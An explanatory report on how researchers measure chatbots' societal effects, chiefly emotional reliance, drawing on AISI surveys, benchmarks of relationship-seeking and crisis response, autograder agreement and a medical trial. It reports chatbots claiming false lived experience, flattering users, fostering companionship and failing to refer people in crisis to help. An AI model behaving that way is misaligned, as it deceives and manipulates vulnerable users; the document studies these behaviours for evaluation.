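# Measuring the societal effects of AI systems through model tests and population surveys

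## What is measured, and who measures it

The societal effects of AI systems are changes in how people feel, think or act across a population, caused by people's use of those systems. Researchers have studied emotional reliance on chatbots most closely. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed a census-representative sample of people in the UK and found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

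That figure shows that the habit is common, but not whether the people who have it are better or worse off. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may feel calmer and then ring a friend, or may gradually stop ringing friends. To find out which happens more often, researchers need to know what chatbots do in such conversations and how the same people would have fared without them. Researchers can't observe the second directly, so most of the difficulty lies in finding a fair comparison.

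### Terms

Emotional reliance, which AISI calls "emotional dependence", means turning to a chatbot for comfort or company so much that its absence distresses the user or its use displaces other support. Definitions vary widely in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, associates emotional dependence with intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Asking a chatbot for comfort once in a year falls far short of that description.

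Psychologists also dispute whether the stronger labels, such as attachment and addiction, fit. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes an *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but did not think the studies showed true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They saw a wide spectrum of involvement. Any figure for prevalence (the share of a stated group that shows a condition within a stated period) therefore depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold on that spectrum.

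The evidence comes in four main forms:

- A model test measures what an AI system says in response to fixed or simulated inputs. No real user takes part.
- A survey asks people about their own use and feelings, so its results are self-reports.
- Conversation logs are the stored text and usage records of real chats. Usually only the company that runs the chatbot holds them.
- A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, for example to a warm chatbot or a neutral one, so that researchers can put later differences between the groups down to the conditions.

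### From a model's behaviour to a population

An estimate of a societal effect has to cover what the model does, how many people encounter that behaviour, how they respond, and what their responses add up to across a population.

Take relationship-seeking behaviour, which Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on her team's work at AISI, defined as output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner. A chatbot that tells people it missed them is one example. Suppose that 10 million people use such a chatbot, that one in ten of them meets the behaviour, and that meeting it raises a person's chance of some bad outcome from 5% to 6%. (These numbers are invented.) The extra cases are then

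N × p × (r₁ − r₀) = 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10,000

where N is the number of users, p is the share who meet the behaviour, and r₁ and r₀ are the risks with and without it. If the difference in risk is really zero, the answer is zero, however many people use the chatbot and however often it says the line. The sum also treats users as separate from one another. If heavy users see less of their friends, the friends lose something too, and the formula leaves them out.

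Different kinds of evidence bear on different links.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it most directly | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Model tests | Whether real users meet the behaviour, and what it does to them |
| How many people meet it | Surveys and conversation logs | Surveys rest on memory and candour; logs usually cover one company's users |
| How people respond | Randomised trials | Whether a few weeks in a study resemble years of freely chosen use |
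| What it adds up to | No single method; estimates combine the other three with population data | Effects on people who do not use chatbots, and changes that build up slowly |

The *International AI Safety Report* cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. That share of ChatGPT's user base is roughly 490,000 people a week. This is a useful count of chatbot users in apparent crisis, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of harm caused by chatbots, and some or all of these people might have been in crisis anyway. The report finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, and it cites studies in which existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use. That would produce a link between use and illness even if chatbots did no harm.

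Cost explains much of the imbalance in the evidence. Gausen ranked five ways of evaluating influence by complexity and expense. Refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model will agree to influence a user under various conditions, are the simplest and cheapest. Automated conversations between the model and a simulated user come next, followed by testing by experts who try to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring of real chat logs, and trials with human participants. The first two are the most common because evaluators can rerun them regularly.

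She objects to relying on them because influence depends on things outside the model. People differ in how susceptible they are, the effect can build up over repeated conversations, and the setting changes how serious it is. A test can reveal a persuasive argument in a model's output, but whether the argument works depends on who reads it and what they already thought. Gausen's team therefore regards trials as the gold standard, and has run a month-long one on relationship-seeking chatbots. That judgement holds for the third link, but her ranking omits surveys. Without surveys or logs, a trial can establish that a behaviour harms people but not how many people encounter it.

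### The layered view of evaluation

This way of thinking draws heavily on *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023), which took its approach from safety engineering. Engineers who worked with hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings used to check each component for ways it could fail, then judge the whole system by the combined results. This method fails when people and software interact freely, because the interaction itself can create danger.

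Weidinger and colleagues proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system, and whether it works equally well for different groups. The systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around the system.

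They used misinformation as an example. A capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who is using the system and whether the application labels its content clearly, so finding out requires studies of people. Any resulting loss of public trust in the media also depends on wider conditions, such as whether fact-checking institutions exist.

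Two of their remarks apply closely to emotional reliance. They cited a hypothesis that feelings of isolation from overusing technology may appear only after frequent exposure, and between a person's sessions, so a test of single conversations would miss them. They also noted that some harms have effects too small to detect in individual users but noticeable across a whole system.

The three layers do not match the four links exactly. Weidinger and colleagues placed questions of adoption within systemic impact, whereas the chain treats exposure as a separate link. This separation is useful because a rare behaviour in a very popular chatbot can reach more people than a constant behaviour in a niche one. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between the layers are gradual.

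The group also collected every relevant evaluation its members and reviewers knew of, up to 10 October 2023, and sorted them by layer. Most were capability tests, and few evaluated human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was especially thin for three groups of harm, including harms to "human autonomy and integrity". The paper's example of these is an AI system that becomes a trusted partner to someone and then uses the rapport to nudge them into unsafe behaviour, which is very close to the worry about companion chatbots. The researchers did not assume that their collection was complete, and it predates the large trials that AISI has since run. The scheme was still in use in 2025, when *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a paper on variation in how people label data, set out the same three layers and likewise warned that capability tests are not sufficient evidence of real-world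 harm.

### AISI's remit

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced AI models since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and its director, Adam Beaumont, linked the new name to "a clearer, more focused remit". Much of its testing concerns cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, and the ability of AI systems to escape human control. Two of its teams study how AI affects people and institutions.

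The Human Influence team mainly runs laboratory studies with human participants. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists three risks for the team to explore: overt persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. The team also surveys public attitudes. In one survey of over a thousand people, most UK respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the team ran dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants over two years.

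The Societal Resilience team, which AISI started in 2025, looks at how people and organisations actually use AI. Its methods include interviews, case studies, field observation, data scraping and experiments on how people use AI in real settings, and it funds outside researchers through a grant scheme called the Challenge Fund. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team's four priorities for 2025:

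- critical overreliance, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks come to depend too much on AI for important decisions;
- emotional dependence, particularly among young people and vulnerable groups;
- fraud and crime, including more convincing scams on a larger scale;
- financial system instability, where many AI agents making interconnected decisions increase volatility in markets.

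AISI chose these risks by asking whether current or near-term AI makes each one possible, whether it could cause serious harm, and whether the team could feasibly track, monitor and mitigate it. The last condition is reasonable for a small team with a limited budget, but it favours harms that people already know how to measure.

Both teams study emotional dependence. Societal Resilience treats it as a priority and is tasked with mapping who uses AI and for what, studying which groups are most vulnerable, and building systems to monitor the risk over time. Human Influence runs the experiments. Together they can cover the middle links of the chain, which is unusual for an organisation better known for testing models.

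In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI covered only societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" and set aside more diffuse economic and environmental effects, reasoning that its strength lies in combining technical tests with analysis of real-world risk. One objection is that this scope leaves out much of what Weidinger and colleagues put in their systemic layer, including labour markets, the creative economy and energy use, and an effect can be large because it is diffuse. Another is that emotional reliance fits the criterion rather awkwardly. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the impact of AI companions appears to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use. A less capable model with an affectionate persona might well foster more reliance than a stronger model without one.

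In practice AISI is less strict than the phrase suggests. Its research agenda lists threats to economic stability from labour market changes among the large-scale risks it wants to model. In February 2026 it also published a pilot study, carried out alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The boundary still matters because ministers have to learn about effects outside it in some other way. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy decisions and guiding work with AI developers as uses for the report.

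### Other governments

Governments have cooperated much less on this question than on testing models. The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 under a different name with members including the US, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada and the EU. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. An international exercise a year earlier tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

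AISI's bilateral work has a similar slant. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute covers evaluation practice and the sharing of research findings, and a joint statement with Germany concerns the safety and security of advanced AI. The publications AISI lists up to October 2026 include no joint project with another government devoted to companionship or emotional reliance. The partnerships it describes as addressing societal questions are with companies. It works with Microsoft on societal resilience and with the voice AI firm ElevenLabs on the implications of synthetic speech.

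Joint projects show only part of what each country does at home. For example, the US standards agency NIST has a programme called ARIA that tests models both on their own and with users. But there is little sign so far of a shared measure of emotional reliance that would let countries compare their figures.

US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), a document from Virginia's legislative services. The report cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots. It also points to cases of delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide that journalists and academics have begun to bring to light. Lawmakers acted without an estimate of how people in general respond to chatbots, which would connect the survey's measure of use to these serious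 individual cases.

### The state of the evidence on companionship

The *International AI Safety Report* rates the evidence on the psychological effects of AI companions as "early-stage and mixed". It defines companions as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, and some have tens of millions of active users. Some studies it cites link heavy use to greater loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. These results may be compatible, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening and deepen it over a year, or help some users and harm others.

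The review also identifies three obstacles to a firmer answer. Independent researchers have little access to records of real conversations. Few studies follow people long enough to detect cumulative effects, although early examples are appearing. Researchers also lack empirical methods for detecting the combined effect of many small changes in individuals across a society, so the fourth link is the weakest.

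Press coverage has sometimes been more definite than the research it describes. The Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report* reported that the review had found that AI companions were making some people lonelier and reducing their social interaction. In the review itself, heavy use is "associated with" loneliness in some studies, a pattern that would also appear if lonely people were more likely to seek out a companion.

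## Testing how chatbots behave

Model tests usually rely on an autograder, a language model that scores other models' outputs against a written rubric. Autograders make it practical to compare dozens of models and to repeat the comparison when new ones come out.

### AISI's test of 100 models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford used this method to find out whether relationship-seeking behaviour was becoming more common. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they evaluated 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025, giving priority to major releases and to successive versions within a family. The models came from large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and from smaller ones such as DeepSeek and Cohere.

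The prompts came from a set the team had built to train and check a chatbot for its randomised trial. Three language models wrote the test cases from a description of the behaviour, a few examples and a scenario, such as a user who wants a fact or one who wants emotional support. Another model rated every case for coherence, relevance and realism, and the team kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. To compare the models, the team took 100 prompts from the part of the set reserved for testing and collected one reply to each prompt from each model, for a total of 10,000 replies.

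GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored every reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The team's definition covers human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. It also covers relationship-building, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

Suppose a user writes, "I handed in my dissertation tonight and everyone I know is asleep." The reply "Congratulations on submitting your dissertation. Would you like help planning your next steps?" would score near the bottom. A reply near the top might be "I've been thinking about you all day! I cried the night I finished mine. Stay up and tell me everything." The warmer reply makes a false claim about the chatbot's past and presses the user to keep talking. The cooler one is accurate, though a lonely user might find it dismissive. The score only describes how a chatbot behaves,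 so a low-scoring reply isn't necessarily good for the user.

To estimate the trend, the team fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

score = a + b × release date + model effect + prompt effect + error

The model effect accounts for some chatbots being warmer than others of the same age, and the prompt effect accounts for some prompts drawing warmer replies from every model. Without these terms, the calculation would treat 100 replies from one chatbot as 100 independent pieces of evidence about the trend. The slope, b, was 0.95 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 1.21. At that rate, models released two years apart would differ by about 1.9 points on a scale whose ends are nine points apart.

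The interval lies well above zero, so the upward trend among these models is fairly secure. Its cause is harder to establish because release date was the only predictor, so the slope combines changes within each developer's range with any change in which developers were releasing models. The regression also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it, so the average reply that people receive could have warmed faster or more slowly than the slope.

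Kirk and colleagues ran the same test on the chatbot from their trial, whose warmth they could set from −1 to +1. The median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28.

### Other tests of companionship

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, counted 14 human-like behaviours separately. A single score for all of them cannot distinguish a joke from a claim to have had a childhood. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, recorded whether a reply encouraged companionship, set boundaries or did both. Other tests check for potentially harmful or inadequate replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of emotional reliance, and Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, measured how models respond to people in a suicidal crisis.

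| Test | What it scores | Inputs | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking, from 1 to 10 | 100 prompts, one reply each | GPT-4.1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Presence of 14 human-like behaviours | 960 five-turn conversations with a simulated user | Majority of three models; a simple count for pronouns |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Four companionship-reinforcing and four boundary-maintaining traits, each low, medium or high | 368 prompts, one reply each | Qwen-3 |
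| OpenAI, original version | Share of replies that comply with its policy on emotional reliance | Difficult cases modelled on real use | OpenAI's grading models |
| Rein and colleagues | Weighted share of clinicians' criteria that the reply meets | 718 scripted conversations | Majority of three models |

In the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user. It opened with questions such as what the chatbot had enjoyed doing as a child, reworded to suit scenarios ranging from making friends with the chatbot to planning a trip. The four models tested, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, behaved similarly. Validating the user's feelings and using first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching, the settings closest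 to emotional support.

The team then checked its measure on 1,101 people, a step that few such tests include. Each person chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, people rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Those who used the first version were also more likely to describe it in language that fits a person.

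This is good evidence that the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot. However, the two versions were very different. The instructions for one said that it was sentient and had a body, while those for the other banned the word "I". The experiment therefore does not establish that people would notice the smaller differences between commercial models. It also measured whether people saw the chatbot as human-like, not whether they relied on it.

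Kaffee and colleagues read Reddit posts about AI companions, chose 53 detailed ones and sorted what people described into categories such as loneliness, grief, love and naming the chatbot. Three language models then wrote prompts for each category. In one prompt, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", while Anthropic's Claude thanked the user and encouraged human friendships too.

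All four models tested in INTIMA showed more companionship-reinforcing than boundary-maintaining behaviour, Gemma-3 most of all and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship. When users disclosed loneliness or distress, it set boundaries as rarely as Gemma-3, while OpenAI's o3-mini set them more often. An overall ranking would not show this difference. It would also depend on a judgement about how a chatbot should respond, because Claude offered distressed users emotional validation, which some clinicians might prefer to an immediate referral.

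Apart from AISI, national institutes have produced little in this area. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It covers five languages in text and speech. AISI modelled the questions on how real users probe a system's identity, which makes the test fairer because users who sincerely wonder whether they are talking to a person may not ask as plainly as a researcher would. Disclosure is only one part of relationship-seeking, since a chatbot can admit to being an AI and then say that it missed the user.

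### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card that describes the model and its safety tests. A test for emotional reliance first appeared in October 2025. It uses grading models to measure the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's default model of August 2025 scored 0.507. The version released on 3 October, after work with more than 170 mental health experts, scored 0.976.

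The baseline was low partly because OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a score of 0.507 does not mean that half of ChatGPT's emotional conversations went wrong. The model did improve on those cases, but a developer that knows where its model fails can fix those failures without fixing every similar one.

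OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card published in August, reported results from a more demanding test, in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies and tries to draw out bad ones. Every message from the model counts towards the score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 on emotional reliance and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.965, compared with 0.989 for the latest version of the model they replaced. OpenAI judged Sol largely comparable with that model, apart from a statistically significant fall on self-harm, from 0.967 to 0.901. In a separate set of difficult cases about users under 18, Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance and Luna scored 0.927.

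Per-message compliance scores can understate the risk of a violation over a whole conversation. If each of 20 replies in a conversation had an independent 0.961 chance of complying, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%. At 0.989, it would be about 20%. These figures are only illustrative, since real violations probably cluster in certain conversations and the simulated users were adversarial. Even so, a gap of under three percentage points per message could make a large difference to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours.

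In tests of voice models, OpenAI reported an emotional reliance score of 0.82 for GPT-Live-1 and 0.88 for the older voice mode. It had built the tests around cases that the older mode handled poorly, which would ordinarily favour GPT-Live-1.

OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards because its policies, graders and datasets change, so the drop from 0.976 in 2025 to 0.961 in 2026 is not evidence of decline. Two cards from October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), still include the simulated-user tests. Both also include MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents the benchmark as a response to the field's focus on emergencies. It also covers topics such as everyday stress and difficult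 relationships.

### Crisis response

Emergencies have attracted the most new benchmarks in 2026. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) is a clinically calibrated benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations. In August the research group Transluce reported on 77 model variants and more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with less clear ones, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide.

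The data company Scale AI released DistressBench in October. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, and each conversation has its own list of criteria, such as recognising the danger or naming a suitable crisis service. A language model drafted the criteria from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians reworded 88.5% of them and added many more. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%.

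The models recognised crises more reliably than they acted on them. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one recommended action on getting help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), written for TIME that month, likewise described chatbots as good at spotting distress but often failing to refer users to resources.

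Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations that fell into this gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic guidance, such as responses that left out the specific service the clinician wanted. The other 5.5% of conversations offered no route to human help, which is a serious failure in this setting.

Reply length complicates the ranking. Longer replies have more chances to satisfy a checklist, but a person in crisis may not read them in full. The top model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell from first place to seventh after a simple adjustment for length.

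### Whether autograders agree with people

Raw agreement is a poor guide to whether a grader is reliable, because two graders who nearly always answer "no" will agree nearly all the time. Researchers therefore use statistics that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, a common one, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is similar and can handle more than two raters.

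Human raters agreed little on some of the behaviours closest to companionship, which makes them a weak benchmark for autograders. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to label 924 exchanges, alpha was 0.616 for claims of a personal history but 0.111 for empathy. For explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user, raters agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was only 0.101 because the behaviour was so rare that chance alone would produce about 95% agreement. The autograders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For empathy, this mostly shows that neither people nor models applied a clear standard for what to count.

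Clinicians agreed more on DistressBench's narrower criteria. Rein and colleagues had three clinicians label replies to 75 of the tasks. The panel of autograders reached a kappa of 0.732 with the clinicians, compared with 0.640 between clinicians. The team did not conclude that the panel was more expert, because a majority of three graders averages out errors that a single rater would make. It also found only weak evidence that the total score tracks clinicians' overall judgement of a reply, so an autograder can be right about each item and still produce a total that does not measure good care.

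The evidence supporting the 100-model test is less direct. Kirk and colleagues asked 297 people to rate and rank conversations with their adjustable chatbot, and the ratings rose steadily as the team increased its warmth. The team had used an autograder to choose that adjustment, so the autograder's judgments of relationship-seeking broadly matched the participants'. But the participants rated versions of only one model, while GPT-4.1 graded 100 models, including some from its own developer. Ibrahim and colleagues used graders from three developers to guard against bias toward a grader's own developer.

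Adding graders has limited benefit. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused INTIMA with a panel of three graders, and all three gave different labels in only about 1.57% of judgements, so a majority label was almost always available. However, three models with similar training could make the same mistake. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of autograders during an evaluation, which would let a team report a grader's errors along with the evaluation results.

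### Single replies and long conversations

Emotional reliance develops over many conversations, but the 100-model test and INTIMA each examine only one reply. Ibrahim and colleagues found that, for nine of the 14 behaviours they studied, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, where a test of single replies would have missed them.

If a rare behaviour had the same small chance of appearing at each of a conversation's five turns, it would first appear after the first turn about 80% of the time. The fact that a behaviour first appears in a later turn therefore doesn't show that chatbots grow more human-like as a conversation goes on. The team's analysis of consecutive messages is more informative. Once a human-like behaviour had appeared, the next message was more likely to contain one too. Some of this could reflect the topic, since a conversation about loneliness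 invites warmth throughout.

It has proved difficult to measure how chatbots' behavior changes during a conversation. Models met 68.5% of the weighted criteria in DistressBench's multi-turn conversations and 74.2% in its single-turn ones, but this may be because the longer tasks were harder. Rein and colleagues tried to find where performance declined by asking clinicians to label each turn. The clinicians' agreement score was about 0.03, close to chance, and the team withdrew the analysis.

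They also released 20 much longer conversations in which trained testers tried to make one Gemini model misbehave. Each had around 40 exchanges, which is still short compared with months of daily use. Eighteen contained at least one violation, and ten involved emotional dependency. The testers were looking for failures and used only one model, so the results are evidence that long conversations can go wrong but give little indication of how often they do.

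### Simulated and real users

Simulated users make long tests affordable, but researchers have to decide how those users behave. Ibrahim and colleagues told their simulated user to keep messages brief, avoid flattering the chatbot and stay on the original question. Human raters gave it 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness. However, a simulated user can sound human without behaving like the people who use companion chatbots, many of whom may flatter the chatbot and wander off the question.

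The team also tried other simulators and other personalities, including a support-seeking user and a sceptical one. The frequencies of individual behaviours changed, but the broad ranking of categories did not, with relationship-building always first. This suggests that simulations are more reliable for showing which kinds of behaviour are most common than for estimating how often a real user will encounter them.

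Small changes in wording can also matter. AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are, meaning how readily they agree with or flatter the user. A direct request, which any user can make, has a much larger effect. In a test by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users asked a chatbot midway through a conversation to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models whose manner was set by written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, more than the trend in the 100-model test would produce in four years.

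Evidence about real conversations could make simulations more faithful. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating simulated users. Researchers still need access to company data with either approach.

### Models that change after testing

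A test result applies to one version of a model, and versions change quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, and its emotional reliance score in the simulated-user test rose from 0.965 to 0.988 and then 0.989. In August the company replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6. Two versions may also share a name. In its card, OpenAI distinguishes the August release of GPT-5.6 Sol from a July release that remained in use in its coding tool.

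A chatbot's behavior also depends on the product built around the model. Most evaluators reach a model through an API, a direct connection for software developers, while most people use an app with its own instructions and safeguards. Transluce obtained special access from three developers to study the difference. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, so the scores may overstate how often users see bad replies.

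OpenAI's Sol scored worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm test, but when the company tried the model on real traffic, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. The adversarial test may have exaggerated the problem, or the check on real traffic may have been too insensitive to detect it.

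### What happened when people used the models

A medical trial provides the clearest evidence that a model's score need not predict a human outcome. In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the answers to the ten scenarios used. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

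Given the full scenario, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often than these participants, in 47.0% of cases, and chose the right action about as often.

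The transcripts help explain the loss. Participants often left out details that the models needed. One participant given a gallstones scenario described severe stomach pain after a takeaway but did not mention where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Participants also failed to use good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but its users included one in their final answers only about half as often.

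Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated ones, which named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, far more often than real people did. Both the simulations and scores on medical exam questions predicted poorly where real people would fail. A developer that relied on either test would have expected the chatbots to help.

The participants acted out scenarios rather than seeking help for their own symptoms, and the three models are now old. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and recover some of the missing details. The trial also used tasks with right answers, which emotional support does not have. But a companion chatbot's effect depends on the same two steps. A user has to write the kind of message that draws out relationship-seeking behaviour and then respond to that behaviour, whether by growing attached, laughing it off or closing the app.

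## Surveys of how many people use chatbots for emotional support

Model tests don't measure how many people encounter the behaviour being tested, so researchers also survey the public. In a survey of 2,028 UK adults between April and June 2025, AISI found that 33% reported using AI for emotional purposes (companionship, emotional support or social interaction) in the past year. Of all respondents, 8% reported doing so weekly and 4% daily.

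In AISI's breakdown, 67% of people answered never, 7% less than once a month, 8% once a month, 6% more than once a month, 8% every week and 4% every day. These add up to 100%, so the weekly figure of 8% excludes daily users, and 12% of the sample used AI in this way at least weekly. Another 15% did so once a month or less, which is nearly half of the 33% who reported any use.

Kirk and colleagues, who ran the survey, found that among the third of respondents who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, about a quarter had used voice assistants such as Alexa, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. People could choose more than one product. Users of dedicated companions made up only about 1.7% of the whole sample, or some 33 people. Tests of general-purpose models therefore cover more of this activity than tests of companion apps would.

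Younger people were more likely to report seeking this kind of contact. Each extra year of age multiplied the odds by 0.98, so a 65-year-old had a little under half the odds of an otherwise similar 25-year-old. Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have sought it. This matters for the accuracy of the 33% figure, which depends strongly on the share of heavy users in the sample.

### Who answered AISI's questions

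AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this a census-representative survey but doesn't mention that the questions were part of the sign-up questionnaire for a trial in which participants would talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the UK census on age, gender and race. They paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing weeks, and excluded anyone who failed checks on attention or engagement.

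This was a sensible way to recruit for a trial. A trial compares randomly assigned groups, so it can detect an effect even if the participants are unusual. But unusual participants can skew a prevalence estimate, and people who already enjoy chatbots are probably more willing to agree to a month of daily conversations with one than people who find them tedious or creepy.

A sample can match the census and still contain too many of the second kind of person. Suppose that heavy AI users made up 40% of the sample but only 20% of the public, and that 60% of heavy users and 15% of everyone else turned to AI for emotional support. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

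Sample: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15% = 33%

Public: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15% = 24%

The nine-percentage-point gap would amount to about five million UK adults. Matching on age, gender and race would remove the gap only if those characteristics fully explained who uses AI heavily.

Kirk and colleagues grouped the participants in their two trials by their attitudes to human-like AI and their interest in AI companionship, and 44% fell into a sceptical group. But the grouping only compares participants with one another, so the proportion of sceptics in the general public could be higher. The sample could instead lead to an underestimate of emotional use if people with a favourite companion had no interest in talking to a stranger's chatbot. An overestimate seems more likely, because emotional use is strongly associated with heavy use of AI in general.

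The executive summary of AISI's report puts the share at "over a third of UK citizens", while the body gives 33%. The rounding is trivial, but the summary also leaves out the one-year window and applies the result to citizens in general, with no mention of how AISI recruited the respondents.

### What the margin of error covers

Surveys usually come with a margin of error, which describes how far a result might stray from the truth because the researchers happened to draw one random sample and not another. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin is

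margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For AISI's two main figures, this gives

33%: 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 2,028) ≈ 0.020, or 2 percentage points

4%: 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,028) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points

The ranges are therefore about 31% to 35% for any use in the past year and 3.1% to 4.9% for daily use. The daily figure has a smaller margin of error in percentage points, but a larger one relative to its size. About 81 people reported daily use, so the true share could be a fifth higher or lower through chance alone.

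The formula assumes that everyone in the population had the same chance of taking part, so it doesn't account for people who never joined Prolific or who saw the trial and declined. If AISI had recruited a hundred times as many people in the same way, the margin of error on the 33% would have shrunk to 0.2 points, but the nine-point error in the invented example would not have changed.

### How other surveys compare

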